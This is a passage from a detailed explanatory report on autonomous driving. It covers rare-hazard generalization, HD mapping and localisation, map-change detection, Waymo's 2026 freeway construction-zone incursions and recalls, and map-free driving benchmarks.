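Before 11 December 2023, the backwards pickup was presumably an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo. The collisions made it a known one, and the update was meant to make it harmless. Uber already knew about jaywalkers in Tempe because its own training covered them, and the NTSB faulted the company for not managing a risk it had anticipated. Only the Waymo failure therefore seems to have been unanticipated, and the company had to discover the problem before it could fix it.

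### Do learned models cope with new cases?

The calculation with 10,000 hazards assumes that each fix removes only one. If each of the 100 fixes also removed 49 related hazards, half the total would disappear. Progress therefore depends heavily on whether a driving system can apply what it has learned to situations it has never encountered. If a self-driving car could handle only what its makers programmed it to handle, as people often say, dealing with the long tail of rare hazards would be nearly hopeless.

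Much recent work starts with vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, and trains them to output a path for the car. The original collections probably include many pictures of horses and sofas, even if the driving data contain none. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, describes these models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations because they have broad knowledge and can reason in steps.

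Xu and colleagues tested the idea on their rare scenes from Waymo's logs. Each model received images from eight cameras and a rough direction (straight, left or right), and had to propose a path for the next five seconds. Human raters had already scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A proposal close to one of these paths received that path's score, and one far from all three received the minimum of 4.

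The best of the systems with published details, Poutine, uses a vision-language model and averaged 7.99. Two others built on the same family of models averaged 7.74 and 7.56. UniPlan, which uses a different technique and no language model, averaged 7.78. Language models help some systems, but Poutine's lead over UniPlan is small, and the other two systems with language models scored below UniPlan. The raters treated 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path, so all these averages are respectable. A system can still average above 6 while producing a few terrible paths, especially since the worst possible score is 4. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

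Before it produces a path, Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and why. Nvidia drew on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries to train and test it, and built a set of examples that link each decision to a visible cause. It then compared the system with a version that learned paths alone. Each version proposed six paths per scene, and Nvidia measured how far the closest one was from the path the human driver took. On a set of challenging scenes, the average error over six seconds fell from 0.99 metres to 0.87 with explanations, or about an eighth. On other scenes held back from training, it fell by only about a twentieth. The explanations therefore seem to help more in difficult scenes.

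However, closeness to a human's path is a weak measure of safety, and Xu and colleagues found that it correlates only loosely with their raters' scores. Nvidia's simulations are more persuasive because the model controlled the car, so its errors affected the situations it faced next. The model left the road 35% less often than the version without explanations and had 25% fewer close encounters.

The explanations may also be unreliable. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model which learns to explain by imitation can cite causes that aren't in the scene, or describe one action and take another. Nvidia added a further round of training that rewarded the model when its explanation matched its path, and agreement between the two improved by 37%.

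Another approach is to generate more examples of rare events. Dashcams record plenty of them, but usually from a single camera, while driving models take several views at once as input. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a video-generating model to fill in the missing views. The front view was still real footage. For the driving test, the software cropped it to imitate a telephoto camera and generated the left and right views. The team then trained the driving model Alpamayo-R1 on these videos and tested it in simulated rare situations, such as work zones and encounters with unusual vehicles.

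| Training of Alpamayo-R1 | Collision rate | Driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| Random drives plus rare events, all views real | 0% | 0.764 |
| Random drives plus rare events, side views generated | 0% | 0.748 |

Ordinary extra driving data accounted for most of the fall in collisions from 58.8% to zero. The sample also seems small. Liu and colleagues used 53 events, but their percentages fit a total of about 18 scored cases, so the difference between 11.1% and zero would be two collisions. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, no collisions in 18 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. There is better support for the finding that generated side views worked nearly as well as real ones, which matters because single-camera video of rare events is much easier to get.

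When Liu and colleagues added rare scenes from Waymo's data, however, the model got worse at complex intersections, and its collision rate there rose from zero to 12.5%, probably one case in eight. They attribute this to Waymo's data having the wrong kinds of rare events. It had no examples of a police officer or worker directing traffic, while Nvidia's had 62, and only 52 examples of cones or faded markings changing the usual route, while Nvidia's had 671. With so few intersection cases, the rise in collisions could also be chance.

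All these tests include only rare events that somebody thought of or recognized before adding them to a benchmark. Xu and colleagues sorted their scenes into 11 categories, and *SteerVLA* (2026), which tests another driving model, uses 11 types of simulated scenario, including one with an approaching emergency vehicle. A good score shows that a model can handle new examples of a familiar kind of problem, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle kinds nobody has thought of.

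Waymo's driving record gives some indirect evidence about how its cars handle unanticipated situations. If 0.03% of its 200 million driverless miles were as unusual as the scenes Xu and colleagues selected, the cars have driven about 60,000 such miles. Engineers can't have written a rule for every such scene, yet the cars evidently got through most of them without a serious crash. Luck accounts for some of this, and so does caution, since slowing down or stopping is an acceptable response to many surprises.

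A learned system can handle some situations that nobody anticipated, and it does so more reliably when they resemble its training data more closely. Nobody can yet predict exactly which new situations it will get wrong, and its confidence scores are a poor guide to its errors. The claim that a car can handle only what its makers programmed is therefore false in general, though it comes close to describing how Uber's 2018 software treated a woman crossing mid-block.

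## What does a detailed map do for the car, and what happens when the road has changed?

An HD map records the parts of the road that don't move, down to the position of each stop line and traffic light, so a self-driving car has less to work out as it drives. But the map shows the road as it was on the day of the survey, and the road may have changed since.

### Making the map

A survey car carrying lidar, cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors drives every lane, usually several times. Each pass produces a long strip of lidar points. The strips don't line up at first, because satellite positioning isn't accurate enough. Software looks for places that appear in more than one pass, such as a kerb corner, and adjusts the car's recorded path to minimise the total mismatch between the strips. Engineers call this SLAM, for simultaneous localisation and mapping. A parked van that appears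 in only one pass is probably not part of the road, so the software removes it.

The result is a precise three-dimensional picture, but it doesn't distinguish a stop line from a patch of white paint. Software and human reviewers label the lane boundaries, crosswalks, signs and signals. They also record how these relate, such as which lane leads into which, which signal controls the left-turn lane, and who has to give way. An ordinary navigation map shows the street and perhaps its number of lanes, but rarely exact positions.

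### What the car gets from it

A detailed map gives the car lane geometry beyond the range of its sensors. If the road bends after the crest of a hill, the planner can slow the car before any camera can detect the bend. The map also includes right-of-way rules, which help the car predict what other vehicles will do. For example, a van approaching on a side road with a stop sign will probably stop.

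Mapping the positions of traffic lights makes them easier for the car to read. In *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011), Nathaniel Fairfield and Chris Urmson of Google described mapping more than 4,000 lights in three dimensions. As the car approaches a junction, the software calculates where each light should appear in the camera image and searches there, which makes it less likely to mistake a brake light or a shop sign for a signal. The map also specifies which lanes each light controls. However, it doesn't include lights put up after the survey, which was an old criticism of Google's cars. Searching the rest of the image as well reduces the risk of missing a new light but causes more false alarms.

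The map also provides a static background against which to compare lidar points. Points that coincide with a mapped wall or kerb probably come from that wall or kerb. A cluster of points where the map shows bare road is probably an object, even if the software has no class for it. This comparison works only if the car's estimated position and heading are accurate. A heading error of half a degree makes everything 100 metres ahead appear 0.87 metres to one side of its true position, so the end of a mapped barrier could look like an object in the lane.

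### Matching lidar scans to the map

In *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps* (2010), Jesse Levinson and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford University presented an influential method for locating a car on a map. Their map divided the ground into a grid of small squares and recorded how strongly each one reflected the lidar's infrared light, so that white paint stood out from asphalt.

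Satellite positioning and motion sensors first give a rough position. The software then tries many small shifts around it, a little to the left, a little further forward, and checks how well the live scan would fit the map at each one. In an earlier version each square had a single fixed brightness. Levinson and Thrun's improvement was to store an average brightness μ and a spread σ, calculated from several passes that could be days or months apart. In simplified form, if z is the brightness the car measures now, the mismatch for a candidate position is the sum over all squares of

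(z − μ)² / 2σ²

and the candidate becomes exponentially less likely as the sum grows.

Suppose the car measures a brightness of 120 in a map square where the average is 150. If the square is part of a lane line that has looked nearly the same on every pass, with a spread of 10, the difference adds 4.5 to the mismatch. If the square is beside the kerb, where parked cars come and go, the spread might be 40, and the same difference adds only 0.28. The method therefore relies mostly on the parts of the road that have stayed the same. Levinson and Thrun reported typical errors of around 10 centimetres, and their car drove itself for hundreds of miles through dense traffic on narrow city streets.

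### How accurate the position has to be

A car 1.9 metres wide in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If its estimated position is wrong by 0.5 metres sideways, the software will steer it that far off centre while still calculating that it is in the middle, which leaves 0.35 metres on one side. An error of 2 metres, which is common with ordinary satellite positioning, would put more than half the car in the next lane.

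Tyler Reid and colleagues, most of them at Ford, worked out the requirement more carefully in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They set a safety target, similar to standards in aviation and rail, that the position error should exceed a safe limit no more than about once in 100 million hours of driving. They derived the limits from US road design standards. These limits are tighter than 0.85 metres because they allow for larger vehicles and for bends.

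| Road | Sideways error the car must practically never exceed | Sideways accuracy needed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.57 m | 0.20 m |
| Local street | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |

The two columns differ by a factor of nearly three. If errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations, and all but one in 100 million fall within 5.73. Dividing 5.73 by 1.96 gives 2.9.

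By this measure, Levinson and Thrun's system was about accurate enough for a freeway but not for a local street, where lanes are narrower and corners sharper. Its typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 centimetres implies that 95% of errors are under about 20 centimetres. In 2018, Guowei Wan and colleagues at Baidu combined lidar with satellite and motion sensors and reported typical errors of 5 to 10 centimetres in city driving. The lower end of that range just meets the requirement for local streets.

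The argument is shaky because it assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. That describes small everyday errors well, but software can also match a scan to the wrong place entirely, for example in a tunnel where every stretch of wall looks alike. These large errors are rare, and good average accuracy is weak evidence about how often they happen.

### When the map is out of date

Modest changes to a road seldom ruin localisation, because most of the scene still matches the map, but they can make the car drive in the wrong place. For example, a road crew might repaint the lane lines a metre to the left but leave the kerbs, poles and buildings alone. The car could still find its position to within 10 centimetres. If it then followed the lane on the map, it would drive a metre to the right of the real one, and the localisation software would not detect a problem.

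A new concrete barrier is dangerous only if the car fails to detect it, and lidar detects large solid objects well. A new stop sign or a reversed one-way street is harder to handle, because the road stays clear and only the rules change. Temporary closures are harder still, because a crew can put cones out at ten at night and collect them at five, which is too quick for any schedule of repeat surveys.

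When the map and the sensors disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on. If it favours the map, the car may follow lanes that no longer exist. If it favours the sensors, the car may treat a strip of tar or a half-erased line as a lane boundary on a road that hasn't changed.

### Detecting changes

A car can check the map while it drives. Software projects the mapped lane lines and crosswalks onto the camera image, and a neural network predicts whether the two match. Waymo wrote in a 2020 instalment of its *Waymo Driver Handbook* that its cars compare live sensor data with the onboard map, reroute around a change if necessary, and share the change with the rest of the fleet.

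*Trust, but Verify* (2021), by John Lambert and James Hays, introduced the first public dataset for detecting map changes. Lambert and Hays searched more than nine months of driving by the fleet of Argo AI, a now-closed self-driving company, and released over 7.8 million images from six North American cities. About 200 of the roughly 1,000 drives included a real map change, which was too few to train a network on. They therefore made artificial examples by altering correct maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk or changing a lane line. They were surprised that networks trained on these examples could recognize some real changes.

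Later researchers have tried to correct the map as well as flag the error. *Mind the Map!* (2023), by Rémy Sun and colleagues, fed an imperfect old map into a network that draws a map from live sensor data. Given a deliberately distorted map, the network scored 38% higher than the same kind of network with no map. But most of a slightly wrong map is right, so a system can score well by copying it. If 98 of 100 lane lines and crosswalks are unchanged, copying the old map gets 98% of them right and misses both changes. In *ExelMap* (2024), Lena Wild and colleagues objected that the usual scores used in such comparisons don't measure change detection.

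Wild and colleagues also found, in *ArgoTweak* (2025), that networks trained on artificial map errors lost much of their performance on real changes, and that training on more realistic edits narrowed the gap. This qualifies Lambert and Hays's more hopeful result without overturning it, since networks can learn something from artificial errors and still miss many real changes.

Even a good change detector produces mostly false alarms when changes are rare. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 has changed, and the detector catches 90% of changes and wrongly flags 1% of unchanged stretches. Out of 100,000 stretches, it flags 90 that have changed and 999 that haven't, so about 8% of its alarms are real. If the company edits the map only after two cars have flagged the same place, it gets 81 real changes and about 10 false alarms, so 89% are real. This assumes the two cars' errors are independent,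 which is often untrue of cars running the same software. The first few cars to arrive also still have to drive with the old map.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Freeway construction was the most serious recurring case of a changed road in 2026. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes at least 24 times.

| Date (2026) | Place | What happened | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone | 1 |
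| 19 April | Phoenix | The same | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into closed lanes | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Includes US 101 near Burlingame | Entered closed lanes | 8 |
| 9 November | Not given | Drove into lanes closed off with cones | 3 |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After the Phoenix events, an internal Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its cars' "awareness and response to freeway closures". Those measures did not prevent the events of 18 May. Elliot Slade, a passenger that spring, told reporters that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. It covered all 3,871 cars with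 Waymo's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver.

Waymo said the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The first is a failure of perception, and the second is a bad response. Waymo didn't say how many cars each cause affected or what the other hazards were. They may include traffic behind the car, because braking hard or stopping in a live freeway lane is also dangerous.

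US federal guidance allows cones along a closed lane to stand about 130 feet (40 metres) apart on a 65 mph road. States can require closer spacing, but even half that distance is four car lengths. Software that detected every cone but treated each one as a small obstacle would find plenty of room to drive between them. To stay out of the closed lane, it has to interpret the row of cones as a boundary and give that boundary more weight than any reason to enter the lane, such as the absence of traffic.

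Neither cause involves the HD map, and Waymo has not described the incidents as map failures. The map may have recorded the closed lanes as ordinary ones, but that is true of every temporary closure, and the rest of the software has to handle it. By contrast, NHTSA says the interim fix in Waymo's separate recall over flooded roads included updated maps.

The road authorities in Phoenix had planned the closures, so with a list of them the software could still have avoided those ramps. Waymo's remedy addressed this with what the company called operational changes to better identify planned construction zones. It also included software to recognize zones more reliably, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo's remote staff were also given more ability to help a car that had entered a zone.

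Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. Holt reported at the time that passengers got freeway trips back gradually from late July, so the June driving may have been without passengers.

### California's restriction

The incursions started again in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Sharing changes across the fleet did not protect the second and third cars, because a car can't report a closure it doesn't recognize.

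The next day, a Waymo tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them, creating a moving roadblock that no map could have contained. The Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

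Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. The dates are slightly uncertain because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, placed the Burlingame entry in the previous week, which fits 9 November better than 5 November. Most accounts, however, treat the Burlingame entry and the 9 November entries as separate events.

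On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order, which became public on 17 November, applies to the permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department stressed that the cars had kept entering active work zones where workers and equipment were present, despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents.

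California has no authority over freeways in other states, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips there too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had offered these trips as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and all five were affected. Waymo said it wanted "to evaluate our performance" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo's service on ordinary streets continues and that it still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

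Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated". No one has reported otherwise about collisions or injuries, but this is limited reassurance because, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 11 entries without a collision in October and November are compatible with a true risk of up to about 24% per entry. The description "largely isolated" is hard to accept after 24 entries in seven months, several of them in groups on the same day.

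The company also points to its overall record, saying that over 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. The figures also combine every kind of road, so a weakness around freeway construction could easily go unnoticed. The DMV and Waymo could both be right, because a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still be unacceptably dangerous to road workers.

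It is unclear whether the June fix made any difference. There were 13 entries in April and May and 11 in October and early November, but a fair comparison needs the number of freeway miles driven, and preferably of construction zones passed, in each period. The fix may have worked in most closures and failed in the rest, but it clearly didn't work well enough to satisfy the regulator.

Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) describes observers puzzled that a company with millions of miles on busy city streets keeps having trouble on highways, which the industry had expected to be easy. Speed is probably part of the explanation. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a row of cones can slow to a crawl or stop while it or a remote worker resolves the problem. At 65 mph, it travels 29 metres every second and can't safely stop in its lane to wait.

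Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, a new one for closed freeway lanes and another for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November. The freeway recall covers all 4,488 of its cars, including the sixth generation. Waymo had no permanent fix for the freeway problem as of 30 November and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Before they can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

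## Can a self-driving car drive on a road that nobody has mapped?

A car without an HD map has to work out the layout of the road from what its sensors detect at that moment, although it avoids the risk of relying on an out-of-date map. Many cars on sale already drive this way while a human supervises. Driverless services have so far kept to areas that their operators chose in advance, and most of those operators also map the areas.

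### What the car has to work out

A self-driving car can find the lane edges fairly easily on a straight road with fresh paint. If there is no paint, it has to infer the lanes from the kerbs, the width of the road and the paths of other vehicles.

Junctions are harder, because lane lines usually end at the stop line and start again on the far side. A car turning left has to choose which lane to enter without markings to follow, and a wrong choice can put it in front of oncoming traffic. It also has to work out which signal governs its lane. If three traffic lights hang over four lanes, the car has to judge from the arrows on the lights, their positions and what vehicles in neighbouring lanes are doing.

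When a bend or a lorry hides part of the road, the software can only predict that part from how roads usually continue. The prediction will often be right, since most lanes continue behind a lorry with little change, but it will be wrong if the lane ends there.

### From camera images to lane lines

In online map building, a neural network uses live sensor data to draw a small map of the road around the car, and redraws it many times a second. Much recent work builds on *MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

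The network first turns each camera image into a coarse grid of numbers, called features, which describe what each patch of the image seems to contain, such as a painted edge. It then transfers these features to a second grid that shows the road from above, with the car in the middle. This second grid usually covers 60 metres along the road and 30 metres across it, divided into 20,000 cells about 30 centimetres square.

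Transferring features from a camera image to the top-down grid is difficult because the image doesn't directly show distance. One solution is to calculate where each grid cell would appear in the image and copy the features from there. Another is to estimate the distance to what each part of the image shows and put its features in the matching cell. Small errors matter more at long range. If a camera is 1.5 metres above flat ground and the software is wrong about its tilt by a tenth of a degree, the calculated position of a line 10 metres away is off by about 12 centimetres, and that of a line 30 metres away by more than a metre.

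The last step turns the grid into lines. *MapGCLR* (2026) traces how this step developed. An early system, HDMapNet, labelled the cells and joined them with hand-written rules. A later one, VectorMapNet, produced the map elements in sequence, and MapTR predicts them all at once. MapTR has a fixed number of slots, typically 50, each of which can hold one line or outline made of 20 points. It starts each slot with a rough guess, then adjusts the points over six rounds, using the grid features around them each time. It then labels each result as a lane divider, a road boundary, a pedestrian crossing or nothing.

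During training, an algorithm pairs each real line with the slot that came closest to drawing it, and the network learns to reduce the remaining error. A lane divider is the same line whether its points run from north to south or from south to north, so MapTR accepts either direction in this comparison. For a closed outline such as a crossing, it also accepts any starting point, so 20 points have 40 valid orders. A small version of MapTR ran 25 times a second on a desktop graphics card.

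The result is a set of lines that doesn't show how lanes connect across a junction or which signal governs each lane, so a car would need further software for both. It also reaches only 30 metres ahead, which a car on a freeway covers in about a second.

### How researchers score the maps

The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies close enough to a real line of the same kind. Closeness is measured as the average distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, in both directions.

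Suppose a stretch of road has four lane dividers and the network proposes five. Ranked from most to least confident, the first, second and fourth proposals are correct and the other two are wrong. When the network finds each of the first two dividers, all its proposals so far are correct, so the precision is 100%. When it finds the third, three of its four proposals are correct, so the precision is 75%. It never finds the last divider, which counts as zero. The average over the four dividers is 69%. Researchers repeat this for each kind of line at permitted distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, then average the results.

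A score of 35 therefore doesn't mean that 35% of the lines are right, and a high score doesn't mean that a map is good enough to drive on. A line that is 1.4 metres out still counts towards the score under the loosest limit, though Reid and colleagues allowed a position error of only about a fifth of that on a local street. A missing kerb at the edge of the grid also counts as much as a missing edge of the car's own lane.

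### Testing on roads the model had already seen

Most of this research uses two public collections of driving data, nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (from six US cities). Both are divided into drives for training and drives for testing, but *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two groups often cover the same streets. In nuScenes, 85% of the test samples came from within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 42% in Argoverse 2.

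The dataset's makers had split it into training and test sets by time. This works well for detecting cars and pedestrians, which will have moved by the next drive, but kerbs and lane lines don't move. A network tested on a street it was trained on can recognize a building or a sign and reproduce the map it learned there, instead of working one out from the camera images. In one example the researchers found, MapTR drew a road edge that no camera could see and a lane divider on the far side of some trucks and barriers. When they trained it on different streets, it drew neither.

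To measure the effect, Lilja and colleagues divided both collections again by location, drawing the regions by hand so that the training and test sets had a similar mix of neighbourhoods and, for nuScenes, of weather and time of day. After this, only about 1% of the nuScenes test samples, and none from Argoverse 2, were within 5 metres of a training sample. The score of MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Across all the line-drawing methods they tested, the average drop was more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. Adding lidar made little difference to the drop.

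Another of their experiments strongly suggests that the low score on separated roads reflects memorization, not just a harder test. They trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives, which gave it more views of the same streets. Its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 on separated roads.

An ordinary navigation map can make the problem worse. *SDTagNet* (2025) describes a network that receives such a map along with the camera images, and reports that these maps increase overfitting when the training and test roads overlap. The maps presumably give the network another clue to where it is.

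### Where scores stand now

*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retrained several older methods on the separated roads and compared them with its own, which drops the top-down grid and lets the network learn how the camera views fit together. The scores from this comparison come from a different portion of the data than the MapTRv2 results above, so the figures differ somewhat.

| Method | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, separated | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, separated |
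|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR (2022) | 50.3 | 19.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| MapTracker (2024) | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning (2026) | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

MapTracker beat MapTRv2 by nearly 15 points on the original nuScenes split, where training and test roads overlap, but by less than one point when the roads were separate, so most of its improvement did not carry over to new streets. MapLightning does much better than MapTracker on separate roads, though its advantage on the original split is small.

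The higher scores on Argoverse 2 suggest that varied training data helps. *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025) attributes them to the dataset's six cities, compared with two in nuScenes. Both datasets are small, with Argoverse 2 covering about 17 square kilometres and nuScenes about 5. A company with a large fleet can train on far more roads, so its models may do much better.

Stored satellite images help too. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines them with live camera images and scores 54.9 on nuScenes, using another division of the roads that also keeps training and test areas mostly apart. On that division, MapLightning scores 45.8 and MapTracker 40.3. MapTracker scores 13 points higher here than in the table partly because the researchers held back different roads, so scores from different divisions aren't comparable. A satellite image is also a kind of map made in advance and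 can go out of date, but one already exists for almost every road.

ReSMap's advantage grows with distance. When the test area expands from 60 by 30 metres to 100 by 50, MapTracker's score drops to 36.2 and that of an older method, StreamMapNet, falls from 33.9 to 23.0. ReSMap's score stays almost level at 54.7. The larger area still includes the road near the car, so the camera-only methods would probably score lower on the outer part alone.

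Driving doesn't necessarily improve in proportion to map quality. Zheng and colleagues fed maps made by different methods into software that predicts where other vehicles will go. Replacing MapTRv2's maps with their own raised the map score from 18.0 to 32.4, but reduced the average error of the predicted paths by only about 7%. Poor map scores on separated roads are strong evidence that the models memorize streets, but this result makes them weaker evidence of how badly a car would drive there.

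### Driving in a city absent from the training data

Lilja and colleagues also tested the models on Argoverse 2 cities that were absent from training. MapTRv2 averaged 45.5 in these cities, compared with about 53 on new streets in cities included in training. On nuScenes it averaged 21.4, but the test areas were districts of Singapore, and the training data always included at least one other part of that city.

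*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, a model that plans a path from camera images. The researchers trained it only on Boston data, then compared its planned paths with the paths human drivers took in Boston and in three districts of Singapore.

| Test area | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths that would hit something |
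|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The path error roughly doubled, and the collision rate rose at least tenfold. Some of the increase is because Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, which makes moving between the two cities unusually hard. The Boston results may also look better than they should, since nuScenes tests models on streets they trained on. The model never controlled a car in this test, even in simulation.

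The same researchers let the model adjust itself during the test without correct answers to learn from, which recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved driving software from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, and found that adapted versions did much better than unadapted ones, even without examples of local human driving. *CityGen* (2026) describes "severe performance degradation" as a common result of moving to a new city, and tries to reduce it by generating training images in the new city's style. It uses HD maps to lay out the roads in those images, so the method still needs maps during development.

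### Driving with only a navigation map

A car without an HD map can still drive on some roads. In 2018, Teddy Ort, Liam Paull and Daniela Rus of MIT demonstrated a system for country roads, later called MapLite, on a Toyota Prius. It took its route from OpenStreetMap, a free map that shows roads as simple lines. The car picked a point on the route within range of its sensors, steered towards it, and then picked another point further on. To stay on the road, it used lidar to find the road surface, which is usually flatter than the ground beside it.

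A 2020 version lined up the navigation map with the road its sensors detected, so it could take the correct turn at a junction without satellite positioning. MIT tested it on more than 15 kilometres of road, with over 100 junction crossings. The tests showed that a coarse map can be enough for finding the way, but they are much weaker evidence about busy city junctions, where the car must also choose among lanes, obey signals and deal with traffic.

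Tesla sells FSD Supervised for use on ordinary roads without an HD map, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued for years that systems that depend on maps are brittle. However, *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy told investors in October 2026 that Tesla was building its own maps. A shareholder had complained about wrong speed limits, poor parking and odd routes, and Elluswamy agreed that Tesla shouldn't depend on other companies' maps. The new system will use information that Tesla's fleet gathers, and will first handle the beginnings and ends of trips.

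Tesla has accepted that it is better for a car to look some things up than to work them out again on every trip. But Lambert goes too far in arguing that Tesla's fleet now does the same job as Waymo's mapping cars, because a stored speed limit is very different from a detailed three-dimensional survey.

Chinese carmakers have also moved away from HD maps. Huawei announced a version of its driving system in 2023 that didn't rely on them, and XPeng and Li Auto followed. *MapNeXt* (2024) described companies' efforts to "trade perception for HD map" as a trend. China allows only licensed companies to survey roads, which makes detailed maps slow and expensive to update. These products are driver-assistance systems that still use navigation maps, and those advertised as having "no HD map" may still store some details about difficult junctions.

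In September 2026, Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London with a licensed driver at the wheel. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the city's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, and that they can go anywhere in London except its airports. Wayve (2026) also advertises a "Global Road Trip" to test how well its software works in new places. These drives cover far more varied roads than any benchmark, but because the company selects them, they don't give a failure rate.

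How reliable a self-driving car needs to be depends on whether a human is supervising it. Suppose a car on unmapped roads needs a human to step in once every 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would step in ten times a year and might consider the system excellent. A driverless fleet covering a million miles a week would meet 1,000 such situations every week with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". The arithmetic supports Waymo's view, though Waymo competes with Tesla and has an interest in saying so.

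### Is mapping worth the trouble?

Critics of HD maps usually argue that the maps become outdated and that nobody can survey every road. Waymo's recent growth weakens the second objection, at least in cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company was making this expansion within a single week. The preparation may have taken much longer, but mapping evidently hasn't stopped Waymo from expanding. The objection is stronger for country roads. The United States has about four million miles of public road, and a quiet lane costs as much to survey as a busy street but brings in far fewer passengers.

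The maps a car builds as it drives are least certain where a map would help most, such as beyond a bend, behind a lorry or across a wide junction. The car could slow down in these places if its software can identify which parts of the map are guesses. When Zheng and colleagues added an estimate of uncertainty to the maps, accuracy on separated nuScenes roads fell from 26.7 to 18.0 for MapTRv2 and from 35.3 to 32.4 for their own method.

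A car can save the map it builds and share it with other cars. *MapGCLR* describes systems that store information from earlier trips and use it on later ones. Only the first car to arrive would then face a completely unmapped road, though its mistakes could also end up in the shared map.

Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Baidu's Apollo Go in China all make detailed maps before they open a driverless service. Tesla's Robotaxi comes closest to an exception, since Tesla doesn't rely on a lidar survey to position its cars. But its unsupervised cars stay inside small zones. The Miami zone, for example, covers mostly West Miami and a strip towards two suburbs, Lambert reports. It is unclear how thoroughly Tesla surveys a zone, or how much it trains its software on local driving, before the zone opens.

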